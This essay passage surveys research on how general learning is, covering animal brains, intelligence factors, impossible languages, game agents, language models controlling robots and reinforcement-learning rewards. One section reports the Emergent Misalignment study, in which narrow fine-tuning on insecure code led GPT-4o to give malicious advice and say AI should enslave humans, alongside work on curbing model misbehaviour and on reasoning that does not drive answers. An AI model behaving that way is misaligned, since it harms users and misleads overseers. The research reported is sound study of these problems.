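An animal with strong biases about what to learn might still have brain tissue that can process a new kind of input. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues tested this by redirecting nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the pathway that normally carries sound. When the ferrets grew up, cells in their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. The cells also formed a map of these angles similar to the one in the visual cortex, though less orderly.

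The ferrets could use what this tissue detected. In an experiment published in 2000, Sur's team rewired only one side of the brain. The team trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light, and showed the light only to the normal side. When the team later showed the light to the rewired side, the ferrets usually went to the spout for light. Their vision through that side was less sharp than normal.

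So the auditory cortex isn't limited to processing sound. But the experiment doesn't show that it could learn to process any kind of input, because signals from neighbouring points in the scene still arrived roughly side by side. LeCun's thought experiment is a much harder test, because the surgeon scrambles the fibres of the optic nerve. The ferrets' success fits Zador's observation that the visual and auditory cortices have similar wiring, which may suit many kinds of orderly input.

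Blind people can learn to use one sense in place of another without surgery. In the late 1960s, Paul Bach-y-Rita built a chair with 400 vibrating points in its back that reproduced the picture from a camera. Blind volunteers learned to recognise common objects from the vibrations, and they did best when they moved the camera themselves. The picture was much coarser than normal sight. Later studies found that the visual cortex of people blind since early childhood is active when they read Braille. Magnetic pulses that disturb this area cause them to make mistakes.

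Reading shows the same flexibility in ordinary brains. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people couldn't read, so a part of the brain is very unlikely to have evolved for it. Yet practised readers of very different scripts use nearly the same small patch of the left visual cortex. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, of whom 10 couldn't read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 as children. The better people read, the more strongly this patch responded to written words. Its response to faces was a little weaker in readers.

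Dehaene calls this neuronal recycling. Reading uses tissue that evolved for recognising objects and is well connected to language areas, and the tissue keeps its earlier biases. Young children often confuse *b* with *d*, for example, because a mirror image of most objects still shows the same object. Cultures may also have fitted writing to the brain, since letters such as T and L resemble the junctions where the edges of objects meet. This suggests that people can learn to read partly because they invented a kind of writing that suits their brains.

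### Does a general factor mean a general mind?

Another way to look for general learners is to test many animals of one species on several tasks. If some individuals do well on all of them, the species may have something like the general factor, *g*, in human intelligence tests. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews this work. In humans, *g* typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in test scores, while in mice it generally accounts for 30% to 40% on tasks such as learning mazes and telling smells apart. Mice that score highly on *g* are also better at finding efficient ways to search a complex maze.

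Results in apes are less consistent. A study of 99 chimpanzees on 13 tasks found a general factor, and about half of the variation in it was heritable. An earlier study of 106 chimpanzees on 15 similar tasks found no single factor. It also found none in 105 human two-year-olds, so the tests may have been unsuitable for detecting one. Comparisons between species give more support for a general factor. In a combined analysis of nine kinds of laboratory test on 24 groups of primates, the great apes outperformed all the others, and one factor predicted 85% of the rankings.

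The percentages for mice can make the evidence sound stronger than it is. Suppose there are $k$ tasks, and every pair of them has the same correlation $r$. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, then accounts for the share

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

With five tasks, this share is 20% even if the tasks have nothing in common. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between animals' cognitive abilities and found an average of only 0.185. For five tasks with that average correlation, the formula gives a share of 35%, in the middle of the range for mice, even though an animal's score on one task predicts only about 3% of the variation on another. Human tests usually have 11 to 17 parts. For one component to account for 40% of the variation in a 14-part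 test, the average correlation has to be about 0.35.

Whether researchers find a general component also depends on the tasks they choose. In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) tested 22 pigeons on associative learning, memory, adapting to reversed rules and reaction time. They found a general component only when they left out reaction time. This result could easily change in another sample, because the birds were few, ranged in age from 1 to 18 years and had different amounts of earlier training.

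Critics also dispute what a general factor would show. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call it a statistical abstraction that doesn't justify conclusions about how minds work. Arden and Zietsch (2017) object similarly in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* points out that if every task in a set depends on associative learning, scores may correlate for that reason alone.

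These objections seem right, and a simpler one is that *g* measures differences between individuals of one species, not how general the species' learning is. If every individual could do everything equally well, there would be no *g*, because there would be no differences to explain. Even a species that could do only five things would have a strong *g* if some individuals did all five better than others. Mice may well have a general factor, but nobody thinks they can learn as wide a range of tasks as people.

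### Languages that no one speaks

Language allows a more direct comparison of human and machine biases. The world's thousands of languages differ enormously, but their grammatical rules depend on phrases, not on counting words. For example, no known language forms a negative sentence by putting "not" after the third word. Linguists call languages that break such universal constraints impossible languages. If these are hard to learn for people but not for a language model, the model has a different inductive bias from people.

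In 2003, Andrea Moro and his colleagues taught German speakers some real rules from Italian or Japanese and some invented rules that involved counting words. The volunteers learned both kinds. Activity in Broca's area, a brain region important for grammar, increased as they improved on the real rules but not as they improved on the invented ones. Adults can therefore learn an impossible rule, though they may treat it more as a puzzle than as language. Each group had only about a dozen people, all of whom already spoke a language fluently, and it would be unethical to raise a child to speak an impossible language.

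Researchers can train language models on impossible languages. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) altered English text in several ways and trained a new GPT-2 model on each version. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence at random, while others used a fixed reordering. In one version, the marker showing whether a verb was singular or plural came four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English most easily, and the researchers concluded that the models do not learn possible and impossible languages equally well.

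*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) disputes this reading. Several of the impossible languages were almost as easy for the models as English, and the hardest was the random shuffle, which would be difficult for any learner. A sentence of ten different words has 3,628,800 possible orders, so choosing one at random can add up to about 22 bits of unpredictable information. Reversing every sentence adds none, because anyone who knows the rule can undo it, so an ideal predictor would soon do about as well on reversed sentences as on ordinary English. The languages with fixed rules are therefore the informative ones, and those were often only slightly harder for the models than English.

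The linguist Tim Hunter raises a second objection, which *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025) lists among other responses. He argues that Kallini and colleagues did not compare impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. If he is right, their results may show only that GPT-2 learns a language more easily when related words are close together, not when its rules depend on phrases.

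*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended the method from English to a range of languages. It measured how well each model eventually predicted the text and how quickly it reached that level. It found no stable boundary between the possible and impossible languages. Each real language resembled its own impossible variants more than other real languages, and the models often learned the variants more easily.

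On this evidence, small language models have some biases about word order, but these don't match the limits of human languages. If anything, the models are more general learners than people within this range of languages, since they learn some that no human community has ever spoken. But they lack a bias that would help them learn real languages from as little speech as a child hears. The comparison with people is still indirect, because these results come mostly from models trained from scratch on modest amounts of text, and nobody has measured how long people would take to learn the same artificial languages.

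### Learning from other people

People had brains much like ours tens of thousands of years before writing was invented, and calculus is only a few centuries old. People have learned to do many more kinds of things since such brains appeared, and most of that increase must come from culture. A medical student, for example, can use discoveries she could never have made herself. Tools also extend what people can do, as in the earlier example of people with cheap chess computers.

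Culture may also help to explain how general learning evolved. Burkart and colleagues point out that an open-ended learner has too many things to pay attention to and too many possible ways to respond, and that a solution that works in the moment may not help it to survive. Watching adults, which have at least survived, can help with all three problems by showing a young animal what to attend to, how to respond and which goals to pursue. Young orangutans, for instance, are very wary of objects they haven't seen their mothers or other familiar animals handle. Burkart and colleagues think that selection for social learning favoured better learning in general, because an animal that watches a skill usually still has to practise it alone.

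Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children and chimpanzees did equally well on tasks about space, quantities and causes. On social tasks, such as learning from a demonstration or following someone's gaze, the children did better than both kinds of ape. The main human advantage at that age therefore seems to be in learning from others. But the social cues came from human experimenters, which may have favoured the children, and they had already had a great deal of practice with people.

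Culture alone doesn't explain how much humans learn either. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among researchers in the United States, learned to follow many spoken requests he had never heard before, such as requests to put one object in another, but he never learned to read a book or teach a class. A human child with a similar upbringing would have learned much more, so human brains must contribute something that bonobo brains don't.

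That contribution could be a better general mechanism, more useful biases, or a stronger tendency to copy and teach. The ferret experiments show that the same cortex can process very different inputs, but ferrets don't learn everything people do, so flexible cortex can't be the whole explanation. The game experiments show that people depend heavily on assumptions that fit the world, but not where those assumptions come from. Testing the same game versions on people who had never used a screen would help separate the effects of video game culture from those of ordinary experience with objects. Separating ordinary experience from inheritance is harder, and of these experiments, the one on one-day-old rat pups comes closest to doing so.

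## Whether broader training gives broader ability

If narrow training makes a narrow learner, broader training should make a broader one. Researchers can test this by training copies of one program on different numbers of task types, then trying each copy on tasks it hasn't seen. The results depend heavily on how different the new tasks are from the training tasks.

### History: DeepMind's agents, 2021 to 2023

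DeepMind's first attempt used computer-generated games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D world of floors, ramps and coloured objects. Each player has a goal, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, and earns reward for every moment it meets that goal. The team used reinforcement learning to train agents on about 700,000 games, then tested the best agent on 11,746 tasks kept out of training, which combined new games and layouts with seven kinds of fellow player. The agent earned some reward on 95% of these tasks, and no person could have solved the rest. Earning some reward was an easy standard to meet, because the agent had to meet its goal for only one moment out of 900.

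The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand, some of which its generator could never have produced. In one, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor that had no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the edge of that floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. But the agent failed when it needed several ramps. It also fell into chasms and got stuck, apparently because the training worlds had never contained a place it couldn't get out of. In another task, it had to lure a player who was following it onto a particular floor, but it never tried to find out how that player would react.

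Broad training also prepared the agent to learn things it couldn't yet do. With half an hour of extra training on each of a selection of hand-written tasks, its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the theoretical maximum, and it learned to lure the other player. An untrained network given the same extra training averaged about 9% and usually earned nothing.

Training on a vast number of games wasn't enough to produce this result. The team also picked games that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at each point, and early in training it used a reward that encouraged exploration. Without either, the agent learned nothing useful.

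In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) added rules that the player had to discover. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a purple cube appear. Each task consisted of several trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The agent's weights stayed fixed, so it had to learn from its memory of earlier trials. It improved with practice on more than 80% of 1,000 new generated tasks. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the people complained that the game lagged.

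This team also compared agents of the same size trained on pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks. The agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks, and the advantage was greater for larger networks. This is good evidence that a wider training scope gives broader ability, at least when the new tasks come from the same generator as the training tasks.

The number of tasks is a poor measure of scope, though. The 25 billion tasks were combinations of 50,000 layouts and 500,000 games, and very few required a player to use one object as a tool to move another. People could do a hand-written task that required this, but the agent couldn't.

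DeepMind tried a more varied mixture with Gato, a single network of 1.2 billion weights trained by imitation on 604 tasks (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022, *A Generalist Agent*). It learned to play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. On more than 450 of the tasks, it got over half the score of the expert it imitated.

To find out which data helped with new tasks, the team left four tasks out of training. The team trained smaller versions of Gato on different parts of the data, then gave each version some demonstrations of the four tasks. It made a similar comparison for stacking blocks of unfamiliar shapes in simulation.

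| New task | Which earlier training helped most |
|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright on a moving cart | All the data, followed by data from the same domain |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | All the data, by a small margin; text and pictures alone did harm |
| Collecting apples in the right order | Data from the same domain, with no gain from adding the rest |
| Boxing on an Atari | None; an untrained network seemed to do best |
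| Stacking blocks of new shapes | Data from the same domain |

Richards cited Gato as evidence that training in the target domain transfers better than training on everything. The block-stacking result supports him, but in the pole and assembly tasks, training on everything transferred better. Data from other domains probably helped when they had something in common with the new task. Reed and colleagues suspect that boxing gained nothing because its images looked so different from the rest of the data.

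### Generated worlds in 2025 and 2026

More recent agents start from much larger models and practise in richer worlds. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a DeepMind agent that practised in scenes produced by Genie 3, a model that generates worlds an agent can explore. The team used city scenes for practice, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and kept natural scenes for testing, with tasks such as finding a red mushroom. The agent improved on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones.

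The scenery changed a lot between practice and test, but most tasks in both involved finding the way to something. The experiment therefore shows that a skill carried over to new surroundings, but is weaker evidence about whether the agent gained new skills. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presents a successor with more advanced physics, which might allow the experiment to be repeated with tasks that involve handling things.

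Different video games demand varied skills. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a model that learned by imitating players in 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. On games it hadn't seen, its success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. If a model trained from scratch succeeded 20% of the time, NitroGen would succeed at most about 30% of the time. Training on many games gave the model a useful start on new ones, but it still had most of the learning to do.

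Language models can practise in another kind of generated world, made of databases and software tools, where a program can check the results of tasks. *Agent-World* (2026) reports improvements on 23 benchmarks from such training, and the improvements grew as the environments became more diverse. In *EnvFactory* (2026), three sizes of model got better at unfamiliar tool-use tasks as the number of training environments rose from 50 to 75 and then to 85. The first increase helped more than the second, but one would expect this even if every environment helped equally, because the first added 25 environments and the second only 10. The paper suggests instead that returns were diminishing.

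The variety of training problems may sometimes matter more than their number. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training the same model to write code on 25,000 real programming-contest problems and on 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds. The model trained on the synthetic problems did better on mathematics, which neither set covered. But because one set was real and the other synthetic, variety may not explain the difference.

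*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an action. In one experiment, the team deliberately narrowed the training scope by using reinforcement learning only on a terminal, where the user types commands. They then measured the model's predictions there and in three other environments.

| Environment | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
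| Terminal (the only one in training) | 32.8 | 47.0 | 14.2 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | 11.5 |
| Search | 20.2 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
| Calls to external tools | 53.5 | 58.5 | 5.0 |

On average, performance in the three untrained environments improved about two thirds as much as in the terminal. *Qwen-AgentWorld* takes this to mean that the model learned general facts about how environments respond, such as how errors spread. That may be right, but the gains in the other environments appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very little time to learn new facts. The training may mostly have brought out knowledge the model already had from its earlier, much broader training. Either way, a narrow final stage can produce fairly broad gains.

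Broader training doesn't guarantee that an agent will cope when the rules of its environment change. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that language agents usually train in a small set of fixed environments, and that their performance often collapses when the available actions or their effects change. XLand's chasms are an early example of this problem.

### Language models that control robots

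In 2022 Richards also said he wasn't convinced that an AI that was really good at coding would be good at other things. Robots now provide a way to test this, because language models can control them by writing and running code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports on a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

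The ten tasks included playing a tune on a toy piano, watering plants and loading a washing machine. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, such as the tune or the chess puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

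GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes on the piano, on an abacus or when fitting parts onto a cart. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and they never got any laundry into the washing machine. The models could read a tune or add two numbers, skills that text teaches well, but they had much more trouble with dishes and laundry, which nobody describes in enough detail to copy. That fits Landgrebe and Smith's point about practical skills, although the models did succeed at some tasks that need precise movements.

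Real robots are harder to control. The robotics company XDOF gave a two-armed robot 16 tasks and repeated each 30 times, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2%. The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

It is less clear whether GPT-6 Astra's ability to control robots transferred from outside its training scope. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, recounts that OpenAI launched the model with demonstrations of office work and 3D modelling. The modelling made people wonder whether it could also control robots. The following week, an OpenAI robotics employee had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. The ability seems to have surprised people after release, but OpenAI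 has robotics staff and may well have included some robot data in training.

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) has better evidence. It compares Playground's robot-control ratings of 21 language models with the models' scores on 13 coding benchmarks. Models that were better at coding were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. This counts against Richards's doubt, although the correlation might arise because developers with more money make models that are better at everything.

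A few of the newest models are much better with robots than their coding scores predict, though others, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, do about as well as expected. On Playground's scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above the rating its coding scores predict, so its odds are about nine times what they would be at that rating. The gap is still 362 points after also accounting for a measure of general ability. Playground believes developers have fine-tuned the leading models for robots, though it can't confirm this from public results. If so, coding skill explains much of the progress up to about September 2026, and a wider training scope explains much of the jump since then.

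Some of the skill a general model shows may also come from a specialised program it works with. In Anthropic's own tests, language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but they could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot.

### Specialists and generalists on the same tasks

The argument from finite resources predicts that a specialist will beat a generalist with the same resources. Gato was an unusually fair test because Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same size on Atari games alone. The Atari specialist beat the average human on 44 games, while Gato did so on 23. Reed and colleagues had kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time, which left it little capacity for its other tasks.

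Results from 2025 and 2026 are more favourable to generalists. *SEAgent* (2025) describes agents that learn to operate ordinary computer programs by practising on them. An agent trained on all the programs at once did worse than agents that each specialised in one. The team then trained a new agent to imitate the specialists' successful attempts before letting it practise on all the programs. This generalist did better overall than the specialists, even with each specialist working on its own program.

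The first generalist had trouble learning all the tasks from scratch at once. The specialists' examples overcame that difficulty, so the initial failure didn't show that the tasks were incompatible. The K2 Team did something similar when it merged its five specialised models. SEAgent's generalist also drew on more training than any one specialist, because it benefited from everything the specialists had practised.

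In robot control, general language models held the top two places in Playground's index in November 2026, ahead of every system designed for robots. GPT-6.2 Astra had odds of about 100 to 1 of outscoring π0, the robot model that led the index in October 2024. Specialised robot models were still improving, but more slowly.

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a smaller test by the data company Toloka. When GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed robot using visual input, it picked out the right object 90% of the time, compared with 30% for a conventional control system. But the general model's advantage depended on how the team used it. When it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test.

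Specialized systems keep some advantages over general ones. On the hardest tasks in one of Playground's real-robot benchmarks, the best language model finished only one in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about \$115. A factory that needs the same movement thousands of times a day couldn't use such a system. Dedicated chess programs also still play far better than language models.

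The models in these comparisons didn't have equal resources, so the results don't refute the argument from finite resources. The developers of GPT-6.2 Astra presumably spent far more on it than anyone has spent on a model for robots alone, which they could do because the same model also writes code and answers questions for paying customers. The results do count against the prediction that specialized models will keep winning in practice. Whether they win seems to depend on how much the tasks have in common and on how cheap or fast the answer has to be.

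### Narrow training with wide effects

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour far outside its scope. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the problem. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to programming, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. It did this about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions.

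Training on the same insecure code didn't have this effect when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, say for a class on computer security. So the model seems to have learned from what the code implied about the assistant's intentions. This breadth is different from the kind in the robot tests, because GPT-4o could presumably have written such answers before, and the training made it more likely to give them. The result shows that narrow training can have broad effects, but not that training on one skill teaches many others.

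*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes attempts to make good behaviour spread in the same way. In experiments on older Claude models, training directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved the model's score on that test, but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour. Training the model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas worked much better. It cut the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task from acting well. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behaved well.

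This resembles the cow and camel problem. Training cases that look like the test fit at least two rules, "act well" and "act this way in situations that look like this", and a model that learned the second would score as well in training as one that learned the first. An explanation of why an action is right fits the first rule much better than the second. That may be why training on explanations generalized further, although the experiments measured the model's behaviour and can't show which rule it learned.

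## Experiments on what a learning signal teaches and leaves out

Most experiments in the previous section changed the tasks a model was trained on. Researchers have also studied the learning signal, by looking for habits that models retain from next-word prediction training and by giving copies of one model different rewards.

### Ciphers and likely sentences

In 2023 McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, predicting that the models would do better when the right answer was likely text. They also expected better results on tasks that are common in text and, to a lesser extent, on likely inputs. In many of the tasks, a fixed rule determines the answer. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. Anyone who knows the rule can decode nonsense as easily as an ordinary sentence. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages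 correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | Correct when common or likely | Correct when rare or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encode in a shift cipher | The input | 21% | 11% |

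In one example, GPT-4 had to recover the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." It succeeded when each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet, but when the shift was 12 places, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The 13-place shift is over 100 times more common on the internet. GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When the numbers were changed to 7/5 and 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

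Bayes' rule gives a simple model of such mistakes:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{cipher}) \propto P(\text{answer}) \times P(\text{cipher} \mid \text{answer})$$

The first factor on the right is how likely the answer is as English, and the second is how well it fits the cipher. For a perfect decoder, the second factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the first makes no difference. But if a network decodes the cipher only roughly, a wrong answer might fit it 100 times worse than the right one. If that wrong answer is also 1,000 times more likely as English, the product of the two factors is ten times larger for the wrong answer than for the right one.

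McCoy and colleagues chose tasks because they expected errors on them, so the 13% figure is weak evidence of how often GPT-4 was wrong in ordinary use. A coding agent could also avoid the problem by writing a short program to decode the message.

OpenAI's o1 had a different final stage of training, in which reinforcement learning taught it to reason through problems before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1. On shift ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

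The effect of task rarity shrank much more. On five pairs of tasks, o1 did about as well on the rare version as on the common one. Some scores were close to 100%, which could have hidden a difference, so the team made two of the tasks harder. When all the words to be sorted began with *i*, o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. When the cipher answers were less likely, it did better with the 13-place cipher than with the 12-place one. Rare tasks also sometimes took more reasoning even where accuracy was the same. For example, o1 formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters.

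Reinforcement learning may not account for all of the improvement, because o1 was also a newer model and could reason at length before it answered. Both experiments used models that are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models decode ciphers. The experiments still show that a preference for likely text can survive later training with a different signal.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

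Developers who train a model on mathematics usually reward it with a verifier, a program that compares the model's final answer with a known one. Conversation has no known answers, so they use a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences to score a whole response. If the two kinds of training produce different abilities, either the prompts or the reward could be responsible. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately.

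They drew 5,000 prompts from each of three sources: competition mathematics; questions with known answers from many subjects, mostly scientific; and open-ended chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pre-trained model with about 4 billion weights, using the same algorithm and number of prompts each time. The reward model was never given the known answers, and it was the only way to score the chat requests.

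The table gives percentages. MATH500 and AIME contain competition mathematics, and AIME is much harder. HumanEval tests programming. For AlpacaEval 2, another language model judges whether a response is better than GPT-4 Turbo's, and the score is the win rate, corrected for response length.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
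| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Gains in mathematics and programming hardly depended on the prompts or the reward. The model trained on chat requests did almost as well on MATH500 as the one trained on mathematics with a verifier, although only 4.4% of the chat requests were about mathematics or statistics. Training on mathematics also improved programming as much as training on chat did. Performance in conversation depended much more on both the prompts and the reward. AlpacaEval scores never rose above about 35% with the verifier, but with the reward model they rose from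 34.3% to 61.2% as the prompts became more open-ended.

Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning, which would explain why it could replace the verifier. Another likely reason is that the original model could already do much of the mathematics and programming. Training on only 1,000 chat requests raised its MATH500 score to 76.4% and its HumanEval score to 83.5%. Its AlpacaEval score, by contrast, rose from 34.8% with 1,000 requests to 61.2% with 5,000, although the model also trained for more steps on the larger set.

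Some of the improvement in programming was in formatting. The HumanEval score rose from 7.3% after one pass through the mathematics prompts with the verifier to 81.1% by the fifth pass. Yin and colleagues attribute most of the early variation to how fast each model learned the response format. They checked the mathematics more carefully and found that reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% of problems to about 20%, while formatting errors were rare both before and after training.

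Another concern is that the chat-trained model may have scored well on conversation because the reward model and the judge favor the same features. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge instead, its score fell from 61.2% to 21.9%, still above the 8.9% scored by the model trained on mathematics with a verifier. On a second conversation test, the chat-trained model kept a large lead after a correction for length and formatting, so a shared bias toward long answers doesn't explain the result. Some other shared bias might, and the study had no human judges to rule that out.

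The same pattern appeared in a model with 8 billion weights. A 3-billion-weight Llama model also improved at conversation only with the reward model, but its MATH500 score hardly changed under any kind of training. It started at 43.6% and ended between 42.6% and 47.8%. Because these changes were all small, their similarity is less informative.

All of these models were small and gave a single response to each prompt. The study didn't cover long projects or models that reason at length. A verifier may also matter more on harder problems. Training with a verifier on mathematics prompts gave a score of 14.3% on AIME, compared with 11.7% for training with the reward model on chat prompts, though two runs of one configuration differed by 1.5 points on AIME by chance. The results also don't test Silver and Sutton's claim that human judgement sets a ceiling, because people can already solve these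 problems.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that training with a verifier mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. They compared models before and after training by giving them many attempts at each problem. Such training might, for example, take a model from solving a problem once in a hundred attempts to solving it half the time.

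Their measure, pass@$k$, is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. If a model makes ten attempts at a problem and two are correct, its pass@1 is 20%. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten attempts, and 56 of them include no correct attempt, so pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or about 53%. The model's pass@$k$ on a test is the average over the test's problems.

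Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. For example, if a model solves each of a test's two problems 5% of the time, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises its success rate on one problem to 90% and lowers its rate on the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

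| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, the model was almost three times as likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but with 256 attempts it solved about 43 fewer problems than before. The result was similar on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The original model could solve 23 of them, and a trained version could solve 19, all among those 23. In one batch of about 50 programming problems, the original again solved more, 23 compared with 20, but the trained version solved one that the original had missed.

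The loss also depended on the training algorithm. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, and three left pass@256 on the 821 problems level with or very slightly above the original model's. Their evidence that this training added few new solutions is therefore stronger than their evidence that it removed old ones.

With so many attempts, some correct answers will be luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' reasoning on the problems they rarely solved. On AIME 2024, the original model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for four of six. Guessing can't explain the programming results, since a guessed program would almost never pass all its tests.

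A verifier that checks only final answers rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound argument, so training can fail to improve the reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes two ways to check for this. One cuts a model's written reasoning short to see whether its answer changes. The other asks a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. The paper concludes that outcome rewards don't ensure that the answer depends on the reasoning or that the reasoning can be verified.

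### Problems with no successful attempts

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why training with a verifier might add little. In GRPO, a common algorithm for such training, the model makes several attempts at each problem. Each attempt then receives an "advantage" that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

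$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

- $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
- $\bar{r}$ is the average reward over the group of attempts.
- $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.
- $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

If one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4, so training makes the correct attempt more likely and the others less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would produce a group of eight with at least one correct attempt less than 1% of the time.

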